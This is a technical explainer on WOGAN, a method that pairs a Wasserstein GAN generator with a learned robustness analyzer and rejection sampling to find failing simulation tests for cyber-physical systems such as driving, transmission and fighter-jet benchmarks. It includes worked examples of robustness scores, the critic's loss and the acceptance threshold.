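# Rejection sampling with a learned analyzer for generating tests that make a system fail

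## Failing tests, robustness scores and how a test generator is judged

Cars, aircraft and medical devices increasingly rely on software that reads sensors and moves physical parts. Engineers call these combinations of software and hardware cyber-physical systems, and usually test them in a simulator before putting them into service. They pick an input, such as a road to drive or 30 seconds of throttle and brake, run the system on it, and compare the output with a written requirement. Searching for inputs that violate the requirement is called falsification. Testers don't need access to the code, because they treat the system under test as a black box that turns each complete input, or test, into an output.

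Rejection sampling with a learned analyzer is one way to search for failing tests. A neural network, the generator, turns random numbers into candidate tests. A second model, the analyzer, trained on earlier runs, estimates how close each candidate would bring the system to failure, and only candidates with promising estimates are run on the system. The results are then used to retrain both models. Researchers at Åbo Akademi University in Finland developed the method and call its main version WOGAN. They also produced much of the evidence about the method.

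### Why runs are scarce and one failure is not enough

The filter makes sense only if running a test takes far longer than predicting its outcome. This is true in the driving simulator BeamNG.tech, where a single simulated drive takes 30 to 40 seconds according to *Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2024). WOGAN was allowed 300 drives per experiment, and one experiment took roughly three to four hours. Training the models took less than 0.02 seconds per round. Proposing a road took longer, about 3 to 9 seconds on average, because many of the generator's roads crossed themselves or turned too sharply and it had to try again.

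Short runs also add up. In *Online GANs for Automatic Performance Testing*, Porres, Rexha and Lafond (2021) looked for settings that made a small processor board draw 6 watts or more. Testing all 479,600 configurations took around 80 hours, at about 0.6 seconds each, and only 4,736 of them (1%) met the target. It was possible to test every configuration of the board, but nobody can test every throttle signal, because the throttle can take any value between 0 and 100 at each step.

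Testers therefore work with an execution budget, a cap on the number of tests they may run. ARCH-COMP, a yearly competition for verification tools, gives each falsification tool up to 1,500 simulations in each of 10 repetitions. It compares tools by simulations used and ignores clock time, partly because entrants run their tools on their own machines (Arjomandbigdeli, Zhou and Bak, 2026, *Large Language Models as Falsifiers for Cyber-Physical Systems*). This favors methods that train neural networks, since their training time isn't counted. One of the competition's systems, a car's automatic transmission, simulates in well under a second. Peltomäki and Porres (2025), in *Requirement falsification for cyber-physical systems using generative models*, found that OGAN, a sister algorithm to WOGAN, spent only 35% of its time on simulation when testing a speed requirement for that car. When tools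 are compared by simulation count, such fast systems stand in for slower ones that a tester might meet in practice.

One failing test is enough to show that a system breaks its requirement, and ARCH-COMP does not require more. Several failures under varied conditions are more useful to the engineer who has to fix the fault, because they make it easier to work out what the failures have in common. Even if a system never fails, a set of tests that push it to its extremes is worth having before the system moves from simulation to the road.

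In lane keeping, a single test may reveal little. Peltomäki, Spencer and Porres (2022), in *Wasserstein Generative Adversarial Networks for Online Test Generation for Cyber Physical Systems*, show two roads that look much the same. The largest share of the car's body to leave its lane is 26% on one road and 99% on the other. They remark that a human would drive both equally well. They want a test generator to produce many failing tests and varied ones, but they admit that these goals conflict, because a generator can easily collect failures by making small changes to one it already has.

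### From a requirement to a score

Take the requirement "speed stays under 120 for 30 seconds". In signal temporal logic, a formal language for conditions on quantities that change over time, it reads □[0,30] speed < 120, where the box means "always". A pass or a fail would be a poor guide for a search, since almost every early test passes and all passes look alike. Researchers instead compute the robustness of the run, here the smallest margin below the limit at any moment:

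robustness = min over t from 0 to 30 of (120 − speed(t))

If the car peaks at 100, its robustness is 20. If it peaks at 123, its robustness is −3 and the test has failed. The sign shows whether the test passed, and the absolute value shows how much the speed would have to change to reverse that result. With a robustness of 20, changing the speed by less than 20 at every instant cannot turn the pass into a fail.

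Arjomandbigdeli and colleagues give two real runs of the transmission model under ARCH-COMP's version of this requirement, which covers only the first 20 seconds. Full throttle at the start, released later, took the car to 119.6, for a robustness of about 0.4. Full throttle all the way took it to 120.2, or about −0.2. The score exposes the first run as a near miss. (That car did pass 120 shortly after the twentieth second, so the 30-second requirement would have failed it.)

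The robustness of a longer requirement is computed from the robustness of its parts. "And" takes the smaller of two values and "or" takes the larger. "Always" takes the minimum over time, "at some point" takes the maximum, and "not" flips the sign.

Neural networks tend to learn better from numbers in a fixed range, so the Åbo Akademi group scales robustness to lie between 0 and 1. Failing runs and runs with a margin of exactly zero score 0. A passing run's score is its robustness divided by the largest possible robustness. Speed in the transmission model ranges from 0 to 125, so the margin is at most 120. The run that peaked at 100 scores 20/120, about 0.17, the near miss scores about 0.003, and the run that peaked at 123 scores 0. The scaled score doesn't show how badly a run failed, so a car that reaches 121 gets the same score as one that reaches 125.

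Choosing the divisor is harder when a requirement mixes quantities. In the OGAN paper, Peltomäki and Porres use the example of a requirement that speed stays below 50 for 10 seconds or the engine exceeds 2,700 revolutions per minute at some point in 30 seconds. Suppose speed can range from 0 to 120 and engine revolutions from 0 to 4,800. In one run, the car's top speed is 5 and the engine peaks at 1,000. The speed part has robustness 50 − 5 = 45 and the engine part has 1,000 − 2,700 = −1,700. Because "or" takes the larger value, the whole requirement has robustness 45.

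A naive scaling divides by the largest robustness that either part could reach, which is the engine's 4,800 − 2,700 = 2,100. This gives 45/2,100, or 0.02, and a model trained on that value would predict that this slow car is close to failing. Peltomäki and Porres instead divide by the maximum for the part that determined the outcome. Here that part is speed, with a maximum of 50, so the scaled robustness is 45/50 = 0.9.

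The drawback of their fix is that the divisor now depends on the run, so scores from different runs can be fractions of different maxima, and the score can jump. If the speed stays at 5 and the engine peaks at 2,744, the engine's margin is 44, speed still decides, and the score is 0.9. If the engine peaks at 2,746, its margin is 46, the engine part decides instead, and the score drops to 46/2,100, again 0.02. An analyzer has to learn this sudden drop from a few hundred examples. Peltomäki and Porres (2022), in *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks*, had already noted that one requirement can mask another even after appropriate scaling, and they wrote a robustness function by hand for a mix of speed and engine revolutions.

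### One failing test, or a source of them

Write *I* for the set of possible tests, *M*(*x*) for what the system does on test *x*, and ρ for scaled robustness. Ordinary falsification is then a one-test problem:

find an *x* in *I* such that ρ(*M*(*x*)) = 0

WOGAN aims to solve a larger problem, the generator problem, which is to train a generator *G* so that its tests are spread evenly over the set *F* of all failing tests. *G* is a function that takes a list of random numbers *z* and returns a test *G*(*z*), and *F* contains every test *x* with ρ(*M*(*x*)) = 0. The requirement of evenness rules out a generator that returns the same failing test every time, which machine-learning researchers call mode collapse. Evenness also depends on how tests are encoded, since an even spread over the curvatures of a road is not the same as an even spread over points on a map.

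Anyone can check an answer to the one-test problem by running the test, but there is no such check for the generator problem. If a thousand tests from a generator all fail, that is good evidence that most of its output fails, but it doesn't show whether there is a whole family of failing tests that the generator never produces. Ruling this out would require knowing *F*, which means running practically every test. Porres and colleagues could do that for their processor board, but it is infeasible for a car on an arbitrary road. In their 2024 paper, Peltomäki and Porres therefore settle for measuring two properties that a perfect generator would have, low robustness and variety.

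### The measures

Quantile scores measure how low the robustness of a generator's tests is. The evaluator draws a sample of tests from the generator, runs them and sorts the robustness values. The lower score is the smallest value for which at least a quarter of the tests are at or below it, and the upper score is the same for three quarters. If eight tests have robustness 0, 0.02, 0.05, 0.10, 0.20, 0.30, 0.60 and 0.90, the lower score is 0.02 and the upper score is 0.30. The outlier at 0.90 affects neither score, which is why Peltomäki and Porres prefer quantiles to the maximum. When one generator does better on the lower score and another on the upper, they give the lower score double weight.

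A generator that repeats one failing test would get a perfect 0 on both, so variety needs its own measure. The diversity score is the number of clusters in a sample divided by the number of tests, where every test in a cluster resembles every other. Ten tests in four clusters score 0.4, and 1,500 copies of one test score 1/1,500. For throttle and similar signals, two tests count as alike if each piece of one is within about 5% of the matching piece of the other. Roads are compared by the distance between corresponding points.

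The score is hard to interpret by itself because it shrinks as the sample grows and clusters fill up. Peltomäki and Porres therefore divide it by the score of an equally large sample of uniformly random tests. If the generator scores 0.24 and random sampling 0.40, the ratio is 0.6, which they class as a moderate loss of diversity. They call this ratio "diversity loss", although a ratio of 1 means no loss. The score also covers passing tests. For failing tests alone, they report a "falsification diversity", defined as the same fraction averaged over samples. Some of the published values are in the hundreds, too large for such a fraction, so they must be something like counts of clusters.

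The falsification rate is the share of repeated attempts that find at least one failing test. It is imprecise when there are few attempts. For seven successes in ten, a rate of 0.7, the OGAN paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.93. The rate also ignores how many failing tests each attempt finds, so an attempt with one failure in 1,500 tests counts the same as an attempt with 900. ARCH-COMP also reports the average number of simulations a tool needed, but only over its successful attempts, which can make a weak tool look efficient. In 2023, the tool NNFal needed an average of 1.5 simulations for the transmission's speed limit but succeeded in only two of ten attempts.

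WOGAN's rate is also not directly comparable with those of other tools. A competition entry starts from scratch and has 1,500 runs to find a failure. In the 2024 evaluation, each WOGAN generator first used 1,500 runs for training, and its rate was then measured on 1,500 new tests.

### The benchmarks

Most of the test problems come from ARCH-COMP. The road problems derive from a separate contest for testing self-driving software.

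| Benchmark | What a test sets | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| AFC27, fuel control | Engine throttle in 10 steps over 50 seconds, plus one constant input | From one to five seconds after a sharp throttle change, deviation from a reference value stays under 0.008 |
| AT1, automatic transmission | Throttle and brake, six steps each over 30 seconds | Speed stays under 120 for 20 seconds |
| AT6 | As AT1 | If the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute, speed stays below 35 for 4 seconds (or 50 for 8, or 65 for 20) |
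| ATX2 | As AT1 | Speed does not stay between 50 and 60 all the way from second 10 to second 30 |
| CC3, chasing cars | Throttle and brake in a model of one car with four in pursuit, 20 steps each over 100 seconds | In every 20-second window, the gap between cars one and two stays at 20 or less, or the gap between four and five reaches 40 |
| CC4 | As CC3 | Within any 30 seconds, a 20-second stretch begins in which cars four and five are at least 8 apart |
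| F16, ground-collision avoidance | Roll, pitch and yaw of a fighter jet at 4,040 feet | Altitude stays above zero for 15 seconds |
| NN, neural magnet controller | Target position of a levitating magnet, three steps over 40 seconds | After straying too far from its target, the magnet returns within two seconds and stays near it for one |
| PM, pacemaker | Lower limit on the heart rate, five steps over 10 seconds | The device delivers between 8 and 15 paces |
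| AmbieGen | A road, as 5, 7 or 9 curvature values | A simplified car, modelled as a point, stays within 4.40 units of the road |
| BeamNG | As AmbieGen, in the BeamNG.tech simulator | At most 95% of the car is outside its lane at any time |

The 2024 paper lists a 30-second window in the formula for AT1, but its label for the benchmark uses the competition's 20 seconds. NN has two versions, NN0.03 and NN0.04, with different tolerances. The pacemaker benchmark counts whole paces, so its robustness takes only a few distinct values and gives a model little to learn from. Peltomäki and Porres left this benchmark out when they evaluated WOGAN but included it when they evaluated OGAN.

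They also dropped competition problems that random search solved more than half the time within 75 runs, and others that at most one tool could solve. This is sensible for comparing tools, but it means the results describe problems of medium difficulty, and a tester with a new system cannot know beforehand whether it will pose such a problem.

### Where the method came from

The line of work began with the processor board. Porres and colleagues had earlier put a learned filter on random tests, and in 2021 they added a generator to propose the candidates. In 2022 Peltomäki and Porres applied the approach to requirements in temporal logic instead of power consumption, and the algorithm was later described in full under the name OGAN. Its generator trains directly against the robustness estimate. Peltomäki and colleagues saw this as a weakness, because such a generator does perfectly well in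 training if it always produces the same good test. Also in 2022, they proposed WOGAN as an alternative. It uses a Wasserstein generative adversarial network, which learns to imitate the spread of its training data. The first paper tested WOGAN only on lane keeping, and the 2024 paper described it in full and extended it to the ARCH-COMP problems. The group's software library, *stgem* (2025), has since been used to develop a third algorithm, based on diffusion models.

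## The two models and one round of training

WOGAN starts with no data and no trained models. It first draws 75 tests uniformly at random, runs them on the system under test, and stores each one with its measured robustness in the test repository. From then on it repeats a cycle until the execution budget runs out:

1. Train the analyzer on all the tests in the repository.
2. Train the generator on small batches from the repository that favor tests with low robustness.
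3. Draw candidates from the generator until the analyzer's lowest estimate so far meets an acceptance threshold, which rises with every draw.
4. Run the candidate with that estimate on the system under test.
5. Add the test and its robustness to the repository.

The algorithm draws, runs and stores one test at a time, but it trains the models only when at least three new tests have been stored since the last training. With a budget of 300 runs, as in the road benchmarks, it trains at 75 tests, 78, 81 and so on up to 297, for a total of 75 rounds. With 1,500 runs there are about 435 rounds. The exact number varies because in these longer experiments WOGAN runs a random test instead of a generated one about a fifth of the time.

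The first version, which Peltomäki and colleagues built for lane keeping, began with 60 random tests and retrained after every new one. Waiting for three tests before retraining saves little time when simulation is slow. In the 2024 evaluation by Peltomäki and Porres, training took up most of an experiment's time only with AmbieGen's simplified car, which simulates almost instantly, and each of those experiments took less than half a minute in total.

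WOGAN creates its networks once, and each round of training continues from the previous round's weights. According to Peltomäki and Porres, OGAN instead restarts its networks from random weights every round and then trains the generator for 375 epochs, compared with two for WOGAN's generator.

### What goes into the generator and what comes out

The generator takes 10 random numbers and returns a test as a list of numbers, each scaled between −1 and 1. For the automatic transmission, the list has six entries for the throttle and six for the brake, and a throttle entry of 0.5 means a setting of 75 out of 100. The network has two hidden layers of 128 neurons and about 20,000 adjustable weights. Peltomäki and Porres kept it small because the repository never holds more than 1,500 tests.

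Using 10 random numbers as input is a compromise, because tests in the benchmarks consist of 3 to 40 numbers and a network learns more easily to map many dimensions to few than few to many. The compromise has a drawback that is missing from the 2024 evaluation. A network with ten inputs can reach at most a ten-dimensional surface, which has no volume in the 40-dimensional space of chasing-cars tests, just as a sheet has no volume in a room. The transmission and fuel-control tests, with 12 and 11 numbers, have a milder form of the same problem. On these benchmarks, training cannot spread the generator's tests evenly over all failing tests, which is the goal of the generator problem. At best, the generator can bend its surface to pass close to many of them.

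Thin surfaces also cause problems when training such a generator in the usual way. In an ordinary generative adversarial network, a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell real examples from generated ones, and the generator learns to fool it. When the discriminator is optimal, the generator in effect minimizes the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which measures how little two distributions overlap. Two thin surfaces in a large space hardly overlap, even when they are close together.

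*Wasserstein GAN* (Arjovsky, Chintala and Bottou, 2017) illustrates this with two parallel vertical lines a distance θ apart. The target data lies on one line and the generator's output on the other. The Jensen–Shannon divergence is log 2 for every θ except zero, so it doesn't indicate which way the generator should move. The Wasserstein distance is |θ|, which shrinks steadily as the lines get closer.

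### Transport cost and the critic

The Wasserstein distance is the cost of turning one distribution into another by moving probability around, where moving some of it costs the amount times the distance. Write *P* for the training data and *Q* for the generator's tests:

W(*P*, *Q*) = the smallest possible average of ‖x − y‖ over all transport plans

A transport plan matches tests *y* from the generator with tests *x* from the training data so that all the probability in both distributions is matched. Suppose a test is a single throttle setting, the training data consists of 80 and 100, and the generator produces 20 and 90 equally often. Moving 20 to 80 and 90 to 100 covers distances of 60 and 10, for an average of 35. Moving 20 to 100 and 90 to 80 covers 80 and 10, for an average of 45. W is the smallest average distance any plan can achieve, which is 35 here.

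Searching through all transport plans is hopeless for a real generator. A theorem called the Kantorovich–Rubinstein duality gives the same number in a form that a neural network can approximate:

W(*P*, *Q*) = max over *f* of (average of *f* over the training data − average of *f* over the generator's tests)

Here *f* can be any 1-Lipschitz function, meaning that its values at two tests never differ by more than the distance between those tests. In the throttle example, *f*(x) = x qualifies. Its average is 90 over the training data and 55 over the generator's tests. The difference, 35, equals the smallest average distance that any plan can move the tests. No other 1-Lipschitz function gives a larger difference.

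The critic is the network that learns *f*. Once it has a good *f*, training adjusts the generator's weights to raise the critic's average value for the generated tests, that is, to minimize the average of −*f*(*G*(*z*)). With *f*(x) = x, this raises the throttle settings toward the training data.

For a training test *x* and a generated test *x̃*, the standard loss that the critic minimizes is

loss = *f*(*x̃*) − *f*(*x*) + 10 · (‖∇*f*(*x̂*)‖ − 1)²

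The difference *f*(*x̃*) − *f*(*x*) is the dual form with its sign reversed, so in the throttle example it averages −35. The rest is a gradient penalty, which pushes the critic toward being 1-Lipschitz. The point *x̂* lies at a random position on the straight line from *x* to *x̃*, and ‖∇*f*(*x̂*)‖ is how steeply the critic's value changes there. A slope of 1 adds no penalty, while slopes of 0.7 and 1.3 each add 10 × 0.3², or 0.9.

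In the first term of the loss, Peltomäki and Porres's 2024 description of WOGAN has *x̂* where the standard loss has *x̃*. This looks like a misprint, since the objective stated just before it compares training data with generated tests. A critic implemented from the printed loss would instead compare training data with blends of training data and generated tests. With *f*(x) = x in the throttle example, the gap would average 17.5 instead of 35.

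The penalty, its weight of 10 and the five critic updates per generator update follow *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani, Ahmed and colleagues, 2017). The critic needs the extra updates because its slope is a useful guide only if *f* is close to the best possible function for the generator's current output.

WOGAN trains on batches of 32 tests and uses two batches per round. If each batch leads to five critic updates and one generator update, as the pseudocode suggests, a 300-run experiment contains only 150 generator updates and a 1,500-run experiment about 870. Gulrajani and colleagues trained their generators of bedroom pictures for 200,000 iterations. A road described by five curvatures is much simpler than a picture, but WOGAN's generator probably still falls somewhat short of matching its training data.

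### How well the gradient penalty works

Arjovsky and colleagues originally constrained the critic by clipping each of its weights to between −0.01 and 0.01, which they called "a clearly terrible way to enforce a Lipschitz constraint". Gulrajani and colleagues showed that clipping drives the critic toward overly simple functions, and that in deep networks it makes the training signal explode or vanish unless someone tunes the clipping bound carefully.

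Their penalty made training much more dependable. They trained 200 randomly chosen network designs on small images, once as an ordinary adversarial network and once as a Wasserstein network with the penalty. At a moderate quality threshold, 147 designs succeeded only with the Wasserstein training, none succeeded only with the ordinary training, 42 succeeded with both and 11 failed with both.

The penalty still doesn't guarantee that the critic is 1-Lipschitz, because it acts only at the sampled points. *Improving the Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (2018) objects that this leaves large parts of the space unchecked. In *Training Wasserstein GANs without gradient penalties* (2021), Kwon, Kim and colleagues report that standard methods failed to enforce the constraint in their experiments, and propose a training method without a penalty.

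Researchers also disagree about whether to penalize slopes below 1, which the definition allows. *On the regularization of Wasserstein GANs* (2017) recommends penalizing only slopes above 1 and finds that training then depends less on the penalty's weight. Gulrajani and colleagues had found in early trials that penalizing slopes on both sides of 1 worked slightly better, but they did not investigate this fully.

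A loosely constrained critic gives a poor estimate of the Wasserstein distance. This matters less in WOGAN because the algorithm uses only the direction in which the critic's value rises. A distorted critic could still send the generator in a bad direction, and the published experiments don't separately measure how often that happens.

### Why a Wasserstein network

Peltomäki and colleagues chose this kind of network to avoid the mode collapse that they feared with OGAN. Arjovsky and colleagues explain why ordinary adversarial networks are also prone to it. Against a fixed discriminator, the generator does best by putting all its output on the few points that the discriminator rates highest. A critic close to its optimum takes the whole distribution into account. Suppose that the generator in the throttle example produced only 80. It would match one of the two training tests, but half of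 its output would still have to move from 80 to 100, so the Wasserstein distance would be 10. The function *f*(x) = x attains that distance, and its slope moves the generator's output toward 100.

There is good evidence for this from image generation. Arjovsky and colleagues trained networks on pictures of bedrooms and saw no mode collapse in any experiment with the Wasserstein version. In one comparison using a plain, fully connected generator, the type WOGAN uses, the ordinary adversarial network collapsed noticeably. *How well do generative models solve inverse problems* (2026) also credits Wasserstein training with significantly reducing mode collapse. But the theoretical argument depends on the critic being near its optimum, and WOGAN's critic gets only a few updates on 32 tests at a time. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee varied tests, and the diversity score is needed to check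 for them.

Two settings in the 2024 version go against the advice of the papers it builds on. One is that Peltomäki and Porres use batch normalization in the critic, which rescales the activity of each neuron by its average and spread over the whole batch. Gulrajani and colleagues leave it out because it makes the critic's output for one test depend on the other tests in the batch, whereas the gradient penalty treats each test separately.

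The other setting is momentum, which carries part of each weight update over into the next. Arjovsky and colleagues found that momentum in the critic's optimizer sometimes made training unstable, and Gulrajani and colleagues set the momentum parameter to 0. The 2022 version of WOGAN did the same, but the 2024 version uses the optimizer's default of 0.9. The experiments that remove or replace parts of WOGAN don't vary either setting, so they don't show whether the changes made WOGAN perform worse.

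### The analyzer

The analyzer solves a regression problem. Its input is the list of numbers that describes a test *x*, and its target is the scaled robustness ρ(*M*(*x*)) that the system under test would produce. Peltomäki and Porres use a small neural network, but note that any suitable regression method could be used.

For tests made of signals, such as throttle and brake, the network is convolutional. It has two layers with 16 filters each. Each filter in the first layer slides along the input and combines two neighboring values, such as the throttle from 0 to 5 seconds and from 5 to 10 seconds, so the same filter can detect a sudden release of the throttle wherever it occurs. After each layer, a pooling step keeps only the larger of every two neighboring values. The result passes through 128 more neurons, and a sigmoid function maps the final number to a value between 0 and 1.

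Road curvatures and the fighter jet's starting angles are not signals over time, so the analyzer for them is a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 128 neurons. The 2022 version used two hidden layers of 32.

In each round of training, the analyzer makes ten passes over the whole repository, with one weight update per pass. A random test from the start of a 300-run experiment therefore contributes to all 750 updates, while a test added just before the last round contributes to only ten. Unlike the generator, the analyzer trains on every test regardless of its score, including the safe ones, so that it can recognize unpromising candidates.

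The repository is small enough for the network to overfit. In the OGAN paper, Peltomäki and Porres observe that the same convolutional network can overfit 300 tests. They did nothing to prevent this because the network seemed to generalize well enough for the generator to work.

### A loss that stresses both ends of the scale

The usual loss for regression is the squared error, under which an estimate that is off by 0.1 always costs 0.01. Peltomäki and Porres wanted errors to cost more when the true robustness is close to 0 or 1. In their view the network doesn't need to be exact as long as it predicts small values for small ones and large values for large ones. They therefore stretch the scale before they compare the estimate ŷ with the true value y:

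*F*(x) = logit(0.98x + 0.01), where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

main term of the loss = (*F*(ŷ) − *F*(y))²

The logit approaches minus infinity as its argument approaches 0 and plus infinity as it approaches 1. The constants 0.98 and 0.01 keep the argument between 0.01 and 0.99, so the logit stays finite.

If the analyzer estimates 0.1 for a failing test, whose true robustness is 0, then *F*(0) = logit(0.01) = −4.595 and *F*(0.1) = logit(0.108) = −2.111. The difference is 2.484, and squaring it gives a loss of about 6.2. If the true robustness is 0.5 and the estimate is 0.6, then *F*(0.5) = 0 and *F*(0.6) = logit(0.598) = 0.397, so the same error of 0.1 gives a loss of only about 0.16. The loss on the failing test is nearly 40 times as large. Even an estimate of 0.02 for a failing test gives a loss of about 1.2, much more than an error of 0.1 in the middle of the range.

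The stretching also suits the network's last step, which is a sigmoid. The logit is the sigmoid's inverse, so the loss roughly compares the values from before that step. With squared error, a network that predicts 0.99 for a failing test learns slowly from its mistake, because the sigmoid is almost flat there and passes back little of the error.

However, the loss treats errors at both ends of the robustness range alike, so estimating 0.9 for a test with robustness 1 adds as much loss as estimating 0.1 for a failing test. The difference between 0.9 and 1 hardly matters when looking for failures, but the data contains many tests with robustness in this range. On the AT6 requirements, which limit the car's speed when the engine runs slowly, a quarter of uniformly random tests have a robustness of about 0.89 or more.

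The loss still separates near misses from failures poorly at the low end of the range. The transmission run that peaked at 119.6 had a scaled robustness of about 0.003. If the analyzer estimated 0 for it, the loss would be about 0.07, less than half the loss for an error of 0.1 in the middle of the range.

The full loss has a small extra term:

0.001 · (*F*(1/2 − (ŷ − y)/2) − *F*(1/2))²

Peltomäki and Porres added the extra term as a precaution. They thought that because *F* is symmetric about 1/2, a network might in principle minimize the main term by predicting 0 when the truth is 1, or the reverse. They never saw this happen, and it can't, because *F* always increases and so the main term is zero only when the estimate equals the truth. An estimate of 0 for a true value of 1 gives the main term its largest possible value, about 84. The extra term does no harm, since it never exceeds about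 0.02.

### Telling the critic and the analyzer apart

The critic and analyzer networks each take a test and return a single number. The critic compares the test with the generator's current training data, while the analyzer predicts what the system under test will do.

| | Critic | Analyzer |
|---|---|---|
| Training material | Batches of 32 tests from the repository, and generated tests that WOGAN has not run | Every test in the repository, with its measured robustness |
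| Output | A number that has meaning only in comparison with the critic's other outputs | An estimate of robustness between 0 and 1 |
| Role | Trains the generator | Selects which candidates to run |
| Use after the experiment | None | Filters the finished generator's tests |

Suppose that early in an experiment the best tests so far have a robustness of around 0.3 and make up most of the generator's training data. The critic gives a high value to a candidate that resembles them, even though it is far from failure. A good analyzer estimates its robustness at about 0.3. Now suppose another candidate would make the car fail in a way that no earlier test has. The critic gives it a low value because nothing in the training data looks like it. The analyzer may estimate a robustness near 0 if what it has learned from other tests applies to this one.

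The critic would learn to distinguish failing tests from the rest, as Peltomäki and colleagues informally describe it, only if the generator's training data consisted entirely of failing tests. The critic never receives a robustness value, and the tests it learns to rate as good change whenever the training data changes. The analyzer's target stays fixed because the system under test doesn't change, and only the number of examples grows.

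The critic's output has no fixed zero either. Adding 100 to all its values would leave its loss unchanged, because the 100 cancels in *f*(*x̃*) − *f*(*x*) and doesn't affect the slope. So a critic value of 7 doesn't measure how close a test comes to failure, and WOGAN could not use it in place of the analyzer's estimate.

The analyzer affects the training of WOGAN's generator only indirectly, by determining which candidates are run and so added to the repository. The OGAN papers call their robustness estimator a discriminator, but Peltomäki and Porres warn in a footnote that it does not play the role of a discriminator in a generative adversarial network. In WOGAN, the critic is the network closest to that role.

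## How the analyzer filters the generator's candidates

WOGAN runs a candidate only if the analyzer's estimate meets the acceptance threshold. A fixed threshold, such as 0.1, could make the search run forever, because early in an experiment the generator may not produce any test that good, or the analyzer may never output so low a number. Peltomäki and Porres therefore start the threshold at 0 and raise it with every draw.

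### The acceptance rule

For each new test, the algorithm sets the threshold to 0, starts an empty priority queue (a list that keeps the entry with the lowest estimate at the front) and repeats these steps:

1. Draw a candidate from the generator.
2. Estimate its robustness with the analyzer.
3. Store the candidate and its estimate in the queue.
4. Raise the threshold by 5% of its remaining distance to 1.
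5. Stop if the lowest estimate in the queue, minus 0.0001, is at or below the threshold. Otherwise, return to step 1.

WOGAN then runs the candidate at the front of the queue and discards the others. On the road benchmarks, where many of the generator's roads are invalid, it keeps drawing until it has a valid road.

The update in step 4 is

new threshold = 1 − 0.95 · (1 − old threshold)

The distance between the threshold and 1 starts at 1 and shrinks by a factor of 0.95 with each draw. After *k* draws the distance is 0.95^*k*, so the threshold is

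t(*k*) = 1 − 0.95^*k*

Suppose that the analyzer gives the first five candidates estimates of 0.62, 0.48, 0.35, 0.41 and 0.20:

| Draw | Estimate | Lowest estimate so far | Threshold | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.050 | Continue |
| 2 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.098 | Continue |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.143 | Continue |
| 4 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 0.185 | Continue |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.226 | Run the fifth candidate |

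The queue makes no difference here because the newest candidate is also the best. It would matter if the fifth estimate had been 0.60 and no later candidate had beaten 0.35. The threshold would then have reached 0.337 on the eighth draw and 0.370 on the ninth, when WOGAN would have gone back and run the third candidate. Because WOGAN starts a new queue for every test, it only uses the entry at the front, so remembering the single best candidate would work just as well.

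The lower the best estimate, the sooner the search ends:

| Lowest estimate so far | Draws before WOGAN accepts it |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 3 |
| 0.2 | 5 |
| 0.3 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 14 |
| 0.7 | 24 |
| 0.9 | 45 |
| 1 | 180 |

Step 5 subtracts 0.0001 to handle the case in the last row, where the analyzer outputs exactly 1 for every candidate. The threshold approaches 1 but never reaches it, so without the subtraction the search would continue forever. With it, the search ends once 0.95^*k* falls to 0.0001 or less, which happens on the 180th draw. OGAN uses the same queue and rising threshold, but its published pseudocode does not include this subtraction.

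### What the queue changed

The first version of WOGAN had no queue, so it ran the first valid candidate to pass the threshold, even if it had already rejected one with a better estimate. Peltomäki and colleagues used a reversed scale in that version, where a high score meant the car was close to leaving its lane. Their target started at 1, and they multiplied it by 0.95 until a valid candidate's predicted score reached it. The cutoffs are the same as in the later version, since 0.8 on the old scale corresponds to 0.2 on the new one. On the new scale, suppose that the third estimate is 0.35 and every later one is 0.45. The later version runs the third candidate after nine draws, while the first version continues until the twelfth draw, when the threshold passes 0.45, and runs a candidate that has a worse estimate than the third.

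How much the queue helps on average depends on the analyzer's estimates. Let *p*(t) be the share of the generator's candidates with an estimate of t or less. With a queue, the search is still going after *k* draws only if all *k* estimates lie above the current threshold, so (ignoring the small tolerance)

chance of needing more than *k* draws = (1 − *p*(t(*k*)))^*k*

If the estimates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this chance is 0.95^(*k*²), and the average is 4.4 draws per accepted test. Without the queue, the exponent is *k*(*k* + 1)/2 and the average is 5.6 draws. The accepted candidate's average estimate is nearly the same, about 0.13 with the queue and 0.12 without it. So under this assumption, the queue mainly saves about one draw per test, because WOGAN can accept a candidate it drew earlier.

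The 2021 algorithm for the processor board also lacked a queue, although Peltomäki and Porres describe its sampling as exactly the same as WOGAN's. Porres and colleagues measured an average of only 2.45 draws per accepted test. Their score was the board's power consumption divided by the 6 watts they were looking for, capped at 1. The target score fell to about 0.90 after two draws and 0.86 after three, so a typical accepted candidate had a predicted consumption of more than 5 watts.

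They compared this with their earlier method, which drew a batch of random configurations, used a learned filter to pick the one with the best prediction, and checked it against a falling target. With batches of 4, the earlier method considered 25.4 candidates for every test it ran. With batches of 32,000, it considered 142,816, almost 30% of the board's possible configurations. The larger batches produced better tests. The algorithm with a trained generator improved more slowly at first, but after 100 generated tests its average score had overtaken that of the large-batch filter.

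Screening that many random configurations is feasible for a board with six settings. A chasing-cars test has 40 numbers, and even 142,816 random draws would cover very little of that space, so the filter depends much more on the generator proposing reasonable candidates.

### How it differs from textbook rejection sampling

Peltomäki and Porres call their rule a form of rejection sampling. The textbook method of that name draws from one distribution, *q*, in order to obtain samples from another, *p*. It accepts a draw *x* with probability

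*p*(*x*) / (*M* · *q*(*x*))

where the constant *M* is large enough that this never exceeds 1. The accepted draws then follow *p* exactly, however different *q* is.

In a system with only two failing tests, A and B, the generator might produce A in 30% of draws, B in 10% and safe tests in the rest. An even spread over the failing tests means *p* = 0.5 for each. The ratio *p*/*q* is 1.67 for A and 5 for B, so *M* must be at least 5. With *M* = 5, the textbook method always accepts B, accepts A a third of the time and never accepts a safe test. Accepted A's and accepted B's each make up 10% of all draws, so A and B appear equally often among the accepted tests.

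WOGAN's filter would not correct the imbalance. If the analyzer correctly estimates a robustness of 0 for both A and B, WOGAN accepts either one as soon as it appears, so A still turns up three times as often as B. Correcting this would require the probability that the generator produces each test, which is hard to compute because it means finding all the random inputs that the network turns into the same test. For tests with more than ten numbers, *q* doesn't exist as an ordinary probability density, since the generator's output lies on a lower-dimensional surface.

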